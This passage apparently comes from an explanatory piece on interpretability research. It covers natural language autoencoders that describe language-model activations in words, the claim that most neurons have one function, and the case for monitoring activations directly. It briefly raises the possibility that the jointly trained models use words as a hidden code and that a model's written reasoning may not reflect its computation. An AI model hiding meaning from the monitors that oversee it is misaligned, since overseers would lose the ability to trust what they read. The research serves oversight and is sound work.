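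Newer tools produce explanations that are easier to read. Anthropic acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the output of earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, is complex and needs interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activations.

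That does not guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. The two models learn together, so they could in principle come to use certain words as a code. Even an accurate description covers everything the activations represent, including things that had no effect on the answer. An investigator who reads that a model was considering a user's suggestion would still have to intervene to find out whether the suggestion affected the answer.

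Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main function, which would make networks much easier to interpret than many had feared. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important advance but does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

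Lindsey says that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.
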